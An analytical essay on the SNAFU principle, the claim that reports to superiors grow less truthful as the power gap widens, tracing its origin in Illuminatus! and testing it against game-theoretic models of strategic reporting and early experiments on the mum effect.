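# The SNAFU principle: does bad news travel upward less truthfully as the power gap grows?

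## What the SNAFU principle claims and how it could be tested

The SNAFU principle is the claim that honest communication fails between unequals, because superiors reward reports that please them and punish reports that do not. People who invoke it usually add that those at the top of a hierarchy therefore lose touch with the facts. "SNAFU" is army slang from the Second World War and stands for "Situation Normal, All Fucked Up". The principle took its name from a 1975 comic novel, and programmers later used it to explain why big organisations go wrong. Most people who have had a boss would accept a weak form of it. It is harder to establish whether reports get less truthful as the power gap widens, and anecdotes aren't enough to settle that.

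The *SNAFU principle* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, illustrates the idea with a fable from the early 1960s. The programmers on a new project tell their leader that it is a crock of shit and smells like a sewer. By the time the complaint reaches a section head, the project is a container of excrement too strong for anyone to abide. The section head tells the department manager that it is a vessel of fertiliser too strong for anyone to abide. The department manager tells the general manager that it contains what helps plants to grow, and is very strong. The general manager, delighted, tells the vice president that it promotes growth and is very powerful. The vice president hurries to tell the president that this powerful software product will make the company grow, and the president looks at it and finds it very good.

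Nobody in the middle of this chain says anything outright false. Excrement is a fertiliser, fertiliser helps plants grow, and a bad smell can be described as strong. Each speaker picks the kindest word that the previous version allows, and the error accumulates. When the product fails, the executives protest that they were misinformed, and the programmers, who told the truth at the start, are demoted or fired.

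### The novel and its afterlife

Shea and Wilson (1975) attribute the principle to Hagbard Celine, a character in *The Illuminatus! Trilogy*. Celine is a lawyer who helps a group of Mohawk move off land that the government wants for a dam, then leaves his office for good and declares war on every government. He explains his reasoning in a treatise titled *Never Whistle While You're Pissing*.

Celine writes that every authoritarian society trains its members to ask themselves whether each desire is safe and whether the boss, the spouse or the church will approve. People at the bottom therefore act on orders and stop relying on what they see and hear for themselves. He calls this not-knowing the "burden of nescience" and thinks a well-paid advertising copywriter carries it as much as a lathe operator does. People at the top carry the opposite "burden of omniscience" because they have to see,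 hear and decide for everybody. They need information from below to do this, but Celine compares the people below to a robber's victim, who won't tell an armed man anything that might make him shoot. He concludes, "Communication is possible only between equals." The official picture of the world stays much the same while the world changes, so he expects the rulers' errors to grow until they end in disaster.

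Celine supports this claim only with the analogy of the highwayman, and offers no examples, figures or comparisons. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a robber meets his victim once and wants a wallet, while a manager reads reports from the same people for years, can check some of them, and can punish a false report as readily as an unwelcome one. Fear of a superior might lead people to flatter or to be scrupulously accurate, depending on what the superior punishes and how often the superior detects false reports.

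The principle may be true, but it came into circulation without evidence, which is unsurprising given the kind of book *Illuminatus!* is. In an interview with Elliot (1980), published in *Searching for Cosmic Intelligence*, Wilson described it as political satire mixed with a detective story, an occult thriller and several other things. He called his early work politically anarchist fiction and said his writing had always contained a good deal of anti-government propaganda, though by the time of the interview he had given up anarchism as an impractical ideal and considered himself a libertarian. He also said he put self-mockery into his work to discourage readers from taking him too seriously. The book grew out of Discordianism, a mock religion devoted to Eris, the Greek goddess of chaos, which Wilson described as a new religion disguised as a complicated joke.

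Wilson kept restating the principle in different words. In an interview published as *Robert Anton Wilson Cosmic Trickster*, he applied it to anyone in a "one-up position" and asked whether anybody present had ever told the complete truth to someone from the government. idleworm's *The Snafu Principle* (2011), a page on a personal website, quotes a longer version in which dismissal and court-martial replace the gun as threats. In that version, Wilson adds that the higher one goes in a hierarchy, the more lies people tell to flatter those above them.

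The Jargon File's wording is different again, and more useful. It attributes the problem to inferiors being rewarded more consistently for pleasant lies than for the truth, an incentive that a superior could in principle reverse. A very powerful boss who reliably promotes people for bringing bad news should hear the truth on the Jargon File's account, but not on Celine's, since the two parties are still unequal.

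### Three versions of the claim

People who cite the principle mix up claims of very different strength, so some notation helps to distinguish them. Let *a* be the receiver's power over the sender minus the sender's power over the receiver. It is zero between equals, positive when a report goes up and negative when it goes down. Let *D(a)* be the average distortion in reports sent across a power gap of *a*.

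| Version | Content | In symbols | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | Subordinates distort some reports to superiors | *D(a)* > 0 for some *a* > 0 | Reports to superiors match what the senders know, in setting after setting |
| Direction claim | People distort reports more when sending them up than when sending them to equals or down | *D(a)* > *D(b)* whenever *a* > 0 and *b* ≤ 0 | The same people soften the same news as much for a colleague or a junior as for a boss |
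| Graded claim | Distortion increases as the power asymmetry increases | *D(a₂)* > *D(a₁)* whenever *a₂* > *a₁* > 0 | Distortion stays level or falls as the superior's power over the sender grows |

The existence claim is easy to establish, since one employee who hid one missed deadline is enough. It becomes interesting only when somebody can say how common the hiding is or how much harm it does. Testing the direction claim requires a comparison. A survey of what people keep from their managers cannot show that they are less truthful with managers than with colleagues unless it also covers what they keep from colleagues.

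Testing the graded claim also requires at least two superiors who differ in how much power they have over the sender, with everything else as similar as possible. Comparing a boss with a colleague is not enough, because candour might collapse as soon as one person has any authority over another and then get no worse as that authority increases. That result would support the claim about direction but not the graded claim. Taken literally, "only between equals" describes this pattern, so the most famous sentence in the literature on the principle does not support its strongest version. Celine's treatise does leave room for degrees elsewhere. In the part that Shea and Wilson print as an appendix to the novel, he sorts families, churches, clubs and corporations by whether they are more authoritarian than libertarian or the reverse.

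### What to measure

Power asymmetry is how much more one party can reward, punish or overrule the other than the other can do in return. It includes control over raises, promotions, references and assignments, and the power to punish, up to dismissal or, in an army, court-martial. The power to overrule is separate, since a surgeon may be able to set aside a nurse's judgement in the operating room without being able to dismiss the nurse. All of these powers have less effect on someone who can easily leave. An engineer with a second job offer has less to fear from a manager than a colleague under the same manager whose visa depends on the job.

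The power gap is defined as a difference, so the sender's power over the receiver counts too. A programmer who alone understands the billing system can give the chief executive very unwelcome news, but job titles don't reflect that power. The parts of the gap can also vary separately, so an experiment that changes only one, such as whether the receiver sets the sender's pay, tests the graded claim for that part but not for the others.

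Upward distortion is any change that makes a report to a superior less accurate than what the sender knows. It comes in several forms:

- omission, as when the smell drops out of the fable's report altogether
- softening, as when excrement becomes fertiliser
- delay, as when a project manager sits on a slipped deadline until after the annual review
- exaggeration, as when "very strong" becomes "very powerful"
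- invention, as when a technician fills in results for a test that nobody ran

Omission and delay are the hardest to catch, because an archive doesn't contain reports that nobody wrote. In Shea and Wilson's novel, for example, a prankster in a department store takes down a notice that forbids sales staff to leave the floor without a superior's permission, and puts up a sillier one that also forbids them to go to the door. He signs it "THE MGT.", like the original, and it stays up for weeks. He concludes that nobody in a rigid hierarchy questions an order that seems to come from above, and that those at the top never see what is going on below. No employee has lied to the management, so a researcher who read every memo in the building would find nothing wrong.

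The definition compares a report with what the sender knows, which may differ from the truth. An honest mistake is not upward distortion, however badly it misleads the boss. This is the right standard for testing a claim about honesty, but it leaves out part of Celine's complaint. His burden of nescience falls on people who have stopped looking. A programmer who suspects a fault but does not run the test has no result to hide when the manager asks, and will pass any comparison of reports with beliefs. Studies that use that comparison may therefore understate how ill-informed a superior ends up.

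### Rival explanations

Suppose a researcher finds that a company's board hears a more favorable account than the factory workers would give. Fear of the board could explain this, but so could several other causes, and a good test has to rule them out.

Retelling loses information even when no one has power over anyone else. If each retelling kept 90 per cent of the detail, the seven retellings in the fable, from programmers to president, would leave about 48 per cent. Random loss should push reports in both directions, while the SNAFU principle predicts errors that favour what the superior wants to hear. Finding that bias would not be quite conclusive, though, because people also drop caveats to shorten a message, which can turn "safe unless it freezes" into "safe".

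Preference divergence, the difference between what the sender and the receiver want to happen, can also distort a report. A plant manager who wants the plant to stay open has reason to overstate its output to anyone who might close it, including an outside investor with no say over the manager's career. Formal models of strategic reporting start from this kind of conflict. Separating its effect from that of power means holding fixed what the two people want and changing only what one can do to the other. This is difficult because the threat of punishment itself gives a subordinate a reason to want the boss uninformed. The term "preference divergence" is therefore most useful for disagreements that would remain if the boss could do nothing to the sender.

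The mum effect, people's reluctance to pass on bad news, appears even between equals and strangers. A study that finds only that employees send good news to the boss faster than bad news therefore can't show an effect of power. It would also have to show that they treat a colleague differently.

Low trust and a sense of futility are harder to separate from the effect of power, since both tend to occur in the same workplaces as overbearing bosses. Trust depends on the particular manager, and two managers with identical powers may differ in whether their staff expect fair treatment for candour. A sense of futility can silence employees who aren't afraid. Someone who has reported the same fault three times and seen nothing happen may stop reporting it. Fear and futility also call for different remedies, since a credible promise of no retaliation should get a frightened employee to speak up but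 not a resigned one.

But distrust and futility may sometimes be effects of power rather than competing explanations. If great power makes managers less trusted or worse at listening, people may report less truthfully because they distrust them or think speaking up is useless. A survey analyst who holds trust constant would then remove part of the effect under study, while one who ignores trust might attribute to power the harm caused by a few untrustworthy people. It is cleaner to vary power in an experiment and measure how both trust and the reports change.

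### Steepness, rank and power asymmetry

Researchers often have to rely on an organisation chart, because measuring who can do what to whom is much harder. A chart shows each person's rank and the organisation's steepness, which is how many layers of authority it has and how unequally those layers share authority. Power asymmetry is the gap in power between two particular people, and it may not match rank or steepness. A café with an owner and one waiter is very flat, but the power gap between them may be very large. A vice president far outranks a clerk, yet the president may be able to dismiss the vice president on a whim, while a union contract protects the clerk from the supervisor. If senior staff turn out to be more candid than juniors, the reason could be a narrower power gap, but it could also be confidence, better information or more time with their superiors.

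Confusion about steepness can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the power gap between a president and a programmer is 12 units, and that the softening at each step adds up along the chain. One company covers the gap in two steps of 6 units and another in six steps of 2. If everyone softens a report by *k* for each unit of power separating them from the person directly above, the president receives 12*k* of distortion in both companies. If each retelling also adds a fixed amount *f*, the totals are 2*f* + 12*k* and 6*f* + 12*k*. The president of the taller company then receives the more distorted report, although the power gap at each step is smaller. If softening instead grows with the square of the gap at each step, the totals are 72 and 24 (in arbitrary units), so the report is less distorted in the taller company.

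The graded claim holds in all three of these cases, so finding out whether tall organisations keep their leaders badly informed does little to test it. Wilson's remark about lies multiplying towards the top is weak evidence for the same reason. A president may hear a more distorted story than a section head simply because it has passed through more people.

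## Formal models of why subordinates shade their reports

Economists have built several models of why subordinates shade their reports, and a boss's power to punish appears in surprisingly few of them. It does appear in the simplest one. Suppose a programmer knows that her company's billing system loses one order in a thousand. Getting the fault fixed is worth *g* to her, because she would stop spending her weekends on complaints. Telling her boss carries a chance *p* of a punishment that would cost her *L*. She reports the fault if

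*g* > *pL*.

If the benefit of reporting a fault, *g*, is 10 in arbitrary units and the chance of being punished for it, *p*, is one in five, the subordinate reports when the punishment is 30, because her expected loss is only 6. She keeps quiet when the punishment is 60, which raises the expected loss to 12. Over many faults, with benefits spread evenly between 0 and 20, the share she hides rises gradually with the punishment, from 30 per cent at a punishment of 30 to 60 per cent at 60.

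That looks like the graded claim, but it rests on two assumptions. The expected punishment has to grow with the boss's power, and the boss has to aim it at people who bring bad news. A boss who could dismiss anyone may never have dismissed anybody for reporting a fault, in which case *p* is close to zero and *L* hardly matters. Bosses also punish people who hide things. Let *q* be the chance that a hidden fault comes to light and *M* the penalty for having hidden it. The programmer now reports if

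*g* + *qM* > *pL*.

A more powerful boss can inflict more of both penalties. If each grows in proportion to the power gap *a*, so that *L* = *la* and *M* = *ma*, the condition becomes

*g* > *a*(*pl* − *qm*).

The effect of power now depends on the sign of the bracket. Suppose both penalties are 30 per unit of power, *p* stays at one in five, and only the share of hidden faults that come to light varies. If one in ten comes to light, reporting a fault carries a net expected penalty of 3 per unit of power, and the programmer hides 15 per cent of faults at *a* = 1 and 30 per cent at *a* = 2. If four in ten come to light, the bracket is negative, so she reports every fault, and a more powerful boss gives her a stronger reason to do so.

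Power can also raise *g*, because a boss with a budget can have the billing system repaired and a colleague can't. If the benefit of reporting also grows in proportion to *a*, then *a* drops out of the inequality and distortion doesn't change with power at all. The point about rewards for pleasant lies in the *SNAFU principle* entry amounts to assuming that *pl* exceeds *qm*. That may be true of most workplaces, but it has to be measured and can't be inferred from how much power the boss has.

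### When sender and receiver want different things

The programmer's only choice is whether to speak. Most reports leave more room for shading. The standard model of how much shading to expect comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Crawford and Sobel asked how much a decision-maker can learn from a better-informed sender who wants a somewhat different decision. Economists now call this kind of model cheap talk, meaning that sending a message carries no penalty in itself and the receiver can't check it.

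In a simple example, a regional manager knows how much money his branch could use well next year. This amount, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 million dollars, and head office knows only that range. Head office wants to grant exactly *x*, while the manager wants *x* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wanted. This is the uniform-quadratic case, which *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) restates and works through for *b* = 0.1, or 100,000 dollars.

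Full honesty can't last in this setting. If head office believed whatever figure it heard, a manager who needed 500,000 would ask for 600,000 and get it. Head office would learn to subtract 100,000, so he would ask for 700,000. Because he would adjust to each correction, head office couldn't work out what he needed from any exact figure he gave.

Vague statements can still be credible, though. Suppose the manager says only "modest" or "large". Head office takes "modest" to mean a need below 300,000 and grants the middle of that range, 150,000. It takes "large" to mean anything above and grants 650,000. A manager who needs exactly 300,000 would like 400,000, which is halfway between the two grants, so he doesn't care which word he uses. A manager who needs 200,000 would like 300,000, which is closer to the smaller grant, so he truthfully says "modest". Saying "large" would bring him more extra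 money than he wants, and with only two words he can't exaggerate by less.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages always take this form: the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. The number of intervals follows from the boundary condition. At each boundary the manager's preferred grant has to lie halfway between the grants on either side, and since each grant is the midpoint of its interval, every interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* intervals and the shortest has length *c*, their lengths add up to

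*Nc* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Because *c* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. In the most informative equilibrium, head office's expected squared error is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The table covers four levels of bias. The "typical miss" is the square root of the expected squared error, and the last column shows what happens if head office lets the manager set the grant himself.

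| Bias *b* | Distinguishable messages | Expected squared error | Typical miss | Typical miss if the manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | $57,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | $126,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | $176,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | $289,000 | $250,000 |

Economists call the one-message case babbling, in which the manager's report gives head office no information. Head office grants 500,000 whatever he says, and its error is the same as if it had never asked.

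Nothing in the calculation depends on rank. A manager with a bias of 0.1 sends the same two messages whether head office can dismiss him tomorrow or has no say over his career. His messages depend on how far his preferences diverge from head office's, so the model supports the claim that reports become less truthful as the power gap grows only if more power widens that divergence. It might do so if head office ends the careers of managers whose branches look weak, because managers then have more reason to make their branches look strong. But a powerful head office can also pay managers in company shares, which should bring their preferences closer to its own. Crawford and Sobel's result gives no reason to expect either effect to be larger.

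The model's badly informed leader also differs from Celine's. When head office hears "large", it grants 650,000, the average need of the managers who use that word. Its information lacks detail but isn't biased toward good news. Low figures are more precise than high ones, since the intervals are shorter at the bottom, where a manager admits to something against his interest. A leader can be systematically deceived only if something stops him from discounting what he hears. Blume and colleagues describe variants in which this happens, including one by Kartik and co-authors in which lying lowers the sender's payoff or some receivers are credulous. That variant allows deception and inflated language, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model a message has no meaning apart from the way senders use it.

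People also appear to be more forthcoming than the theory predicts. In the experiment in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders revealed more about the true state than the most informative equilibrium predicts, and receivers relied on their messages more than predicted.

### The power to overrule

These models do include one part of power asymmetry, which is who makes the decision. In every row of the table, head office does better by handing the decision to the manager than by asking him for a report and deciding for itself. The manager takes *b* too much, but he uses everything he knows. Head office does better by keeping control only when *b* exceeds about 0.29, and by then his reports are worthless. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a boss should prefer delegation to communication as long as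 the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the boss's own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the boss worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

So a boss who keeps the right to overrule gets less information. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, studied a boss and an agent who have to adjust several related activities to local conditions. If the activities are complementary, meaning that more of one raises the value of another, the boss can always get more informative reports by sharing control. This is closer than anything in the original model to the claim that reports become less truthful as the power gap grows, because reports improve as the boss gives up some power to decide. However, fear plays no part in this result, since the model includes no punishment.

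Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, found a related distortion when the two sides agree on almost everything. An adviser recommends one of several projects, and the boss can accept it or reject them all. The adviser ranks the projects as the boss would, but ignores what the boss would gain by doing none of them. When rejection is moderately attractive, the adviser tends to favour whichever project will look better to the boss, even if another would be better for both adviser and boss. For example, an engineer might recommend a familiar design over a superior one because she expects the boss to reject the superior one. Adams and Ferreira's model of company boards applies a similar logic to chief executives who fear interference.

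### Pay that depends on the boss's opinion

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) brought a boss's control over pay into the theory. Firms can often reward effort only through a supervisor's subjective judgement. Prendergast showed that this gives workers a reason to agree with the supervisor, even when nobody is vain or cruel.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic mechanism. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best value of a design parameter, and has a rough estimate of his own. An employee can investigate, and the harder she works, the more accurate her finding will be. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge her effort only by how close her answer comes to his.

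Suppose a subordinate must report the right thickness for a steel bracket to her boss, and her tests indicate 10 millimetres. If she has no idea what he thinks, her best guess at his estimate is her own finding, so she reports 10. If she knows that he favours 6, her best report is 6, and he learns nothing from her tests. If he only hints at 6, and the hint is as good a guide to his estimate as her tests are, her best report is 8, halfway between the two.

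The size of the bonus doesn't affect any of these figures. In this simplified version, she reports her best guess of what the boss believes if there is any bonus, and she is free to say 10 only if there is none. Her report therefore becomes distorted once the boss has some control over her pay, but the distortion doesn't grow as he gains more. This fits the direction claim but not the graded one.

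A distaste for lying changes this. Suppose she knows the boss's figure, and dislikes departing from her own finding with a strength of *c*, while her pay penalises departures from his figure with a strength of *w*. With squared losses, she moves a fraction *w*/(*c* + *w*) of the way towards his figure. If her finding is 10 millimetres and his figure is 6, she reports 9 when *w* is a third of *c*, 8 when the two are equal, and 7 when *w* is three times *c*. Distortion now rises with the boss's power, though each equal increase in *w* adds less. So whether the yes-man mechanism supports the claim that distortion grows with the power gap depends on whether people resist lying at all, which is a question for experiments.

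In Prendergast's model, strong incentives make subordinates work harder but report less honestly, so a firm may do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort. The desire to conform also tends to centralise decisions.

Yes-men agree with the boss, even when the boss expects bad news. They should tell a boss who is convinced that the project will fail that it is failing, which is the opposite of what happens in the fable about the growing plants. The two explanations can therefore be told apart by what pessimistic bosses hear. Subordinates who fear punishment for bad news will give cheerful reports to optimists and pessimists alike, whereas subordinates who want to match the boss will give the pessimist a gloomy one.

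Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argued that firms respond to supervisors' favouritism by making pay less sensitive to performance and by allocating rewards through bureaucratic rules, even though they know the rules will sometimes give a bad result. One reason is that monitoring supervisors' decisions more closely would itself create yes-men. Their argument makes comparisons between companies hard to interpret. If firms take discretion away from bosses in the jobs where flattery would do most harm, the bosses who keep their power are in jobs where flattery does little harm. A survey could then find no link between power and distortion even if power causes distortion.

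### Adding layers

Long before these models, Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), argued that a report loses information each time an official retells it, and that these losses accumulate on the way up. If six officials each pass on 90 per cent of what reaches them, 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, of the original information reaches the top.

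Like the loss in the fable's seven retellings, this loss doesn't depend on anybody's power. Adding a second, independent chain of six would raise the chance that any given detail reaches the top from 53 to 78 per cent, even if nobody became more willing to report bad news. Tullock and Downs also thought that officials slant their reports in their own favour, which calls for a different remedy.

The calculation changes when the people in the chain act strategically. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to a sender who can reach the decision-maker only through intermediaries. In the simplest equilibria, where nobody randomises, the outcome depends on the intermediaries' biases but not on their order. Intermediaries never improve a report in these equilibria, and fewer outcomes are possible as any one of them becomes more biased.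 An intermediary whose interests match the decision-maker's does no damage, so a report can pass through six such layers without losing anything. None of these results holds once people randomise their messages, and an intermediary can then even help.

Random loss can also improve communication. Blume and colleagues showed that if roughly one message in 126 gets garbled, the receiver's expected squared error at *b* = 0.1 falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200. They trace the idea to an example of Roger Myerson's in which the sender has an unreliable carrier pigeon and releases it in only one of two situations. When no bird arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or never left, and so reacts less sharply to silence. This makes the sender willing to communicate at all. The gain is only about 3 per cent, too small to justify losing messages deliberately, but it shows that the cumulative-loss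 argument doesn't always hold.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) models a chain in which only the person at the bottom sees the facts and everyone above can only pass on or conceal what they receive. It uses Bayesian persuasion, a framework in which each person commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and the others can see that rule. This is a reasonable description of a fixed testing protocol, but it fits informal conversation poorly.

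In a simple example, three projects in ten are sound. The chief executive continues a project if it has at least an even chance of being sound, and an engineer wants every project to continue. The engineer's best rule is to mark every sound project green, along with three in seven of the unsound ones. A green project then has an even chance of being sound, so the chief executive continues 60 per cent of projects, half of them unsound. Now suppose the reports pass through a vice president who would continue a project only if it were at least 80 per cent likely to be sound. She would withhold the engineer's green reports, and without them the chief executive would cancel every project. The engineer therefore has to mark fewer unsound projects green, so that a green project is 80 per cent likely to be sound. Unsound projects that continue fall from 30 per cent of all projects to 7.5 per cent.

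The vice president has improved the chief executive's information by being hard to convince. She didn't punish anyone, and apart from her place in the chain, she could have been the engineer's subordinate. More generally, Mahzoon found that when the final choice is between two actions, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much information reaches the top, however many others there are. But in the simplest version, no information gets through if two people in the chain have sharply opposed preferences. A seminar abstract also titled *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* describes two natural strategies for the person at the bottom of such a chain, which are to persuade the immediate superior or to persuade whoever in the hierarchy is hardest to persuade.

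Mahzoon's proof implies that every outcome of his model can arise in an equilibrium where only the first person conceals anything and all the intermediaries pass on everything they get. The engineer shades his report because he knows what people further up would block. A researcher who compared real memos at each level would find that only the engineer had concealed anything, and would blame him instead of the people whose blocking he anticipated.

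### The middle-manager argument

Writers on the forum LessWrong have made a looser and more pessimistic argument about layers of management. It began with Zvi Mowshowitz's series of posts *Immoral Mazes*, inspired by *Moral Mazes*, a book of case studies of companies with many such layers. Raemon's *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* isolates one hypothesis from the series.

The argument is that middle managers lack direct contact with reality. In a simple firm, the chief executive sees whether the firm makes money and the widget-maker sees whether the widgets work. A middle manager learns about both only from other people. With three layers of middle managers, those in the central layer never talk to anyone who deals directly with a real problem. Nobody can easily tell whether they do their jobs well, so their superiors promote them based on visible signs of progress, and people learn to produce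 those signs. Those who care most about advancement get promoted and then promote others like themselves. Raemon thinks this compounds over generations of hiring, until managers only pretend to produce the signs and assume that everyone else is pretending too.

Under this hypothesis, distortion comes more from selection than from fear. People who shade their reports get promoted, and those who do so without fear do at least as well as those who are afraid, so a promise of no retaliation would do little. The hypothesis concerns the depth of the hierarchy and does not imply that distortion rises with the power gap between any two people. Power still matters, because the selection depends on superiors' control over promotions.

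Raemon's evidence is a handful of anecdotes, one of which bears on power more directly than the theory does. A woman he calls Beth worked at a company of about 500 people under a manager who misrepresented the team's numbers. She met regularly with the manager's boss, whom she knew and thought well of, but she still seems to have waited months before raising the problem. She expected a long conflict that would make her life much worse. When she did speak plainly, the boss was too busy to act. Her direct access to him didn't help much while her manager could still make trouble for her.

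Raemon calls the arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy" and says it would be fair to ask for empirical work on how often the problem occurs and how large it is. I agree, and the hypothesis especially needs a comparison group, since managers also exaggerate in small firms. *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes*, another post on the forum, compares Mowshowitz's theory with *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book that explains rulers' conduct by how many key supporters they need to keep. Mowshowitz's theory implies that a deep government bureaucracy is about as bad under an elected president as anywhere else, while the book's theory implies that depth hardly matters as long as the person at the top answers to many people. Neither theory is specifically about the accuracy of reports, but comparing them separates steepness from power, which most of this literature doesn't do.

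### Expecting a second check

By contrast, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) concluded in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that screeners in a hierarchy can be more lenient, because someone else will also review the project. They compared hierarchies, in which a project needs the approval of several people in turn, with organisations in which one person's approval is enough to launch it.

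Suppose a good project gains as much as a bad one loses. A manager with the final say should approve any project with a more than 50 per cent chance of being good. Now add a superior who rejects 80 per cent of the bad projects she forwards and 20 per cent of the good ones. If she forwards a project with a probability *s* of being good, the expected gain is proportional to 0.8*s* and the expected loss to 0.2(1 − *s*), so forwarding is worthwhile whenever *s* exceeds 20 per cent. The superior's check therefore leads her to forward projects with a 20 to 50 per cent chance of being good, which she would have rejected if the decision were hers alone.

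The same reasoning applies to warnings. A technician who isn't sure that a crack matters loses little by reporting it if an inspector will look before anyone shuts the plant. People at the top of steeper hierarchies should therefore hear more from below, and hear it earlier. This prediction assumes that everyone wants what is best for the organisation and that nobody is penalised for a false alarm. If each rejected proposal carries a penalty, the manager becomes stricter about what to pass up, because the second check might reject it and make the manager look foolish. Sah and Stiglitz's model and the SNAFU principle therefore make opposite predictions about the same change in an organisation, which made the later field test worth doing.

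### Dysmemic pressure

McEntire (2024), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, tries to combine several of these ideas into one theory. He takes the breakdown of communication from Crawford and Sobel and the yes-man from Prendergast. He adds work on cultural evolution by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how ideas spread for reasons other than their truth. He uses "dysmemic pressure" to mean a selection force that favours ideas and reports that help the individuals who pass them on but harm the organisation. Game theory is meant to explain why nobody gains by being the only honest person, and cultural evolution why the falsehoods spread. McEntire argues that simple stories travel better than complicated ones, that people copy those with prestige, and that whoever reports red when everyone else reports green is seen as the problem.

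McEntire's combination is useful mainly for its second half, which addresses why a whole company would settle on one particular false story, something none of the economic models explains. He also makes predictions that bear directly on whether reports become less truthful as the power gap grows. He expects more accurate reports from people who have secure jobs or could easily work elsewhere, meaning that candour improves as the boss has less power over them. He expects reports to get worse when the person who receives them also evaluates the sender. An organisation could test that by moving appraisals to somebody else while keeping the reporting line the same.

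But the theory is less firmly derived than it looks. Its one formula makes pressure depend on incentive divergence, ease of transmission and the cost of verification, and McEntire calls it a heuristic rather than a derived result. The prediction about career incentives doesn't follow directly from Crawford and Sobel, as he says it does, because their model contains no careers or punishments, only a difference over what the receiver should do. Job security matters in that model only if it changes the bias, *b*, and that step needs an argument. He also treats babbling as the eventual outcome in organisations with divergent interests. But babbling is an equilibrium of the model at every level of bias, even zero, because a sender has no reason to speak carefully to someone who isn't listening. It becomes the only equilibrium when the bias is large enough.

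McEntire illustrates the theory with three well-known failures, but they can't test it because he doesn't look for companies that stayed well informed under the same pressure. One of the three, Wells Fargo, fits the SNAFU principle poorly. Employees at the bank opened about 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. By McEntire's account, the ethics hotline received reports and regional managers raised concerns, but the company discounted them. Because superiors had been told, the case doesn't support a theory of upward distortion. The phone maker Nokia fits better. McEntire's account of it draws on 76 interviews by Vuori and Huy, who described middle managers afraid of top managers and passing optimistic reports up to them.

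The claim that an organisation under strong pressure can recover only through an outside shock is the hardest to test, because if an internal reform works, a defender can always say that the pressure wasn't strong. McEntire concedes that the framework gives no point estimates and that nobody has yet measured the pressure.

### What happens when only power rises

The table shows what happens in each model when the superior's power over the sender increases and everything else stays fixed, including what the two people want, how many layers separate them and how often the superior checks.

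| Model | Main cause of distortion | Effect of more power alone | Bearing on the three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected punishment | Penalties for bad news outweigh penalties for hiding it | More distortion if bosses mostly punish messengers, less if they mostly catch and punish concealment | Graded claim, on a condition that needs measuring |
| Crawford and Sobel | Preference divergence | None from the power to punish, unless it changes the divergence | Existence claim only |
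| Dessein; Alonso | Preference divergence where the boss keeps the decision | Reports can become less informative as the boss keeps more control | Graded claim, for the power to overrule and only in some settings |
| Prendergast | Pay that depends on agreement with the boss | A jump when the boss gains control of pay, then level unless people dislike lying | Direction claim; graded claim with a cost of lying |
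| Tullock and Downs, cumulative loss | Number of retellings | None | None of the three, since equals would lose as much |
| Ambrus and colleagues; Mahzoon | Preferences of the people in the chain | None from the power to punish; a sceptical intermediary can improve reports | Existence claim only |
| Raemon | Promotion of people who look successful | None stated, though control of promotions drives the selection | Existence claim, mostly about steepness |
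| Sah and Stiglitz | Honest errors of judgement | None from the power to punish; adding a recheck sends more upward | Counts against equating steepness with silence |
| McEntire | Rewards for reports that please, reinforced by imitation | More distortion | Graded claim, asserted and not derived |

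## Laboratory experiments on giving bad news to superiors

In a laboratory, a researcher can give someone bad news, choose who ought to hear it and record how much gets through. The researcher also knows what the sender knew, which nobody can establish from an archive of company memos. An experiment should therefore be the cleanest way to test how reports change when a superior has more power and everything else stays the same. Few of the best-known experiments vary power in this way. Most study news passed between equals or compare a boss with a colleague, so they bear more on whether bad news is reported less truthfully to superiors than on whether truthfulness falls as the power gap grows.

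### Bad news between equals

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the mum effect in 1970. According to *The MUM Effect*, a summary of the research by the consultancy The Decision Lab, they recruited people for a supposed comparison of deodorants. While each participant worked, a message came in that someone called Glenn Lester should phone home at once because there was very good (or very bad) news for him. The staff then left, and Lester, who was part of the experiment, walked in.

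Of the 36 participants, 35 told Lester that there was a message. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that when the news was good, 82 per cent also told him it was good. When the news was bad, only 26 per cent told him so, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. With 36 participants, those percentages correspond to 14 of 17 people and 5 of 19.

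Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to exclude working relationships and any obvious reward or punishment for the messenger. Lester had no authority over anybody, so there was almost no power gap, yet people passed on 82 per cent of good news and only 26 per cent of bad news. The same figures for staff reporting to managers would therefore not show that fear of management was the cause. To support the claim that bad news travels upward less truthfully as the power gap grows, studies would have to find a difference wider than these 56 percentage points when the listener is a boss.

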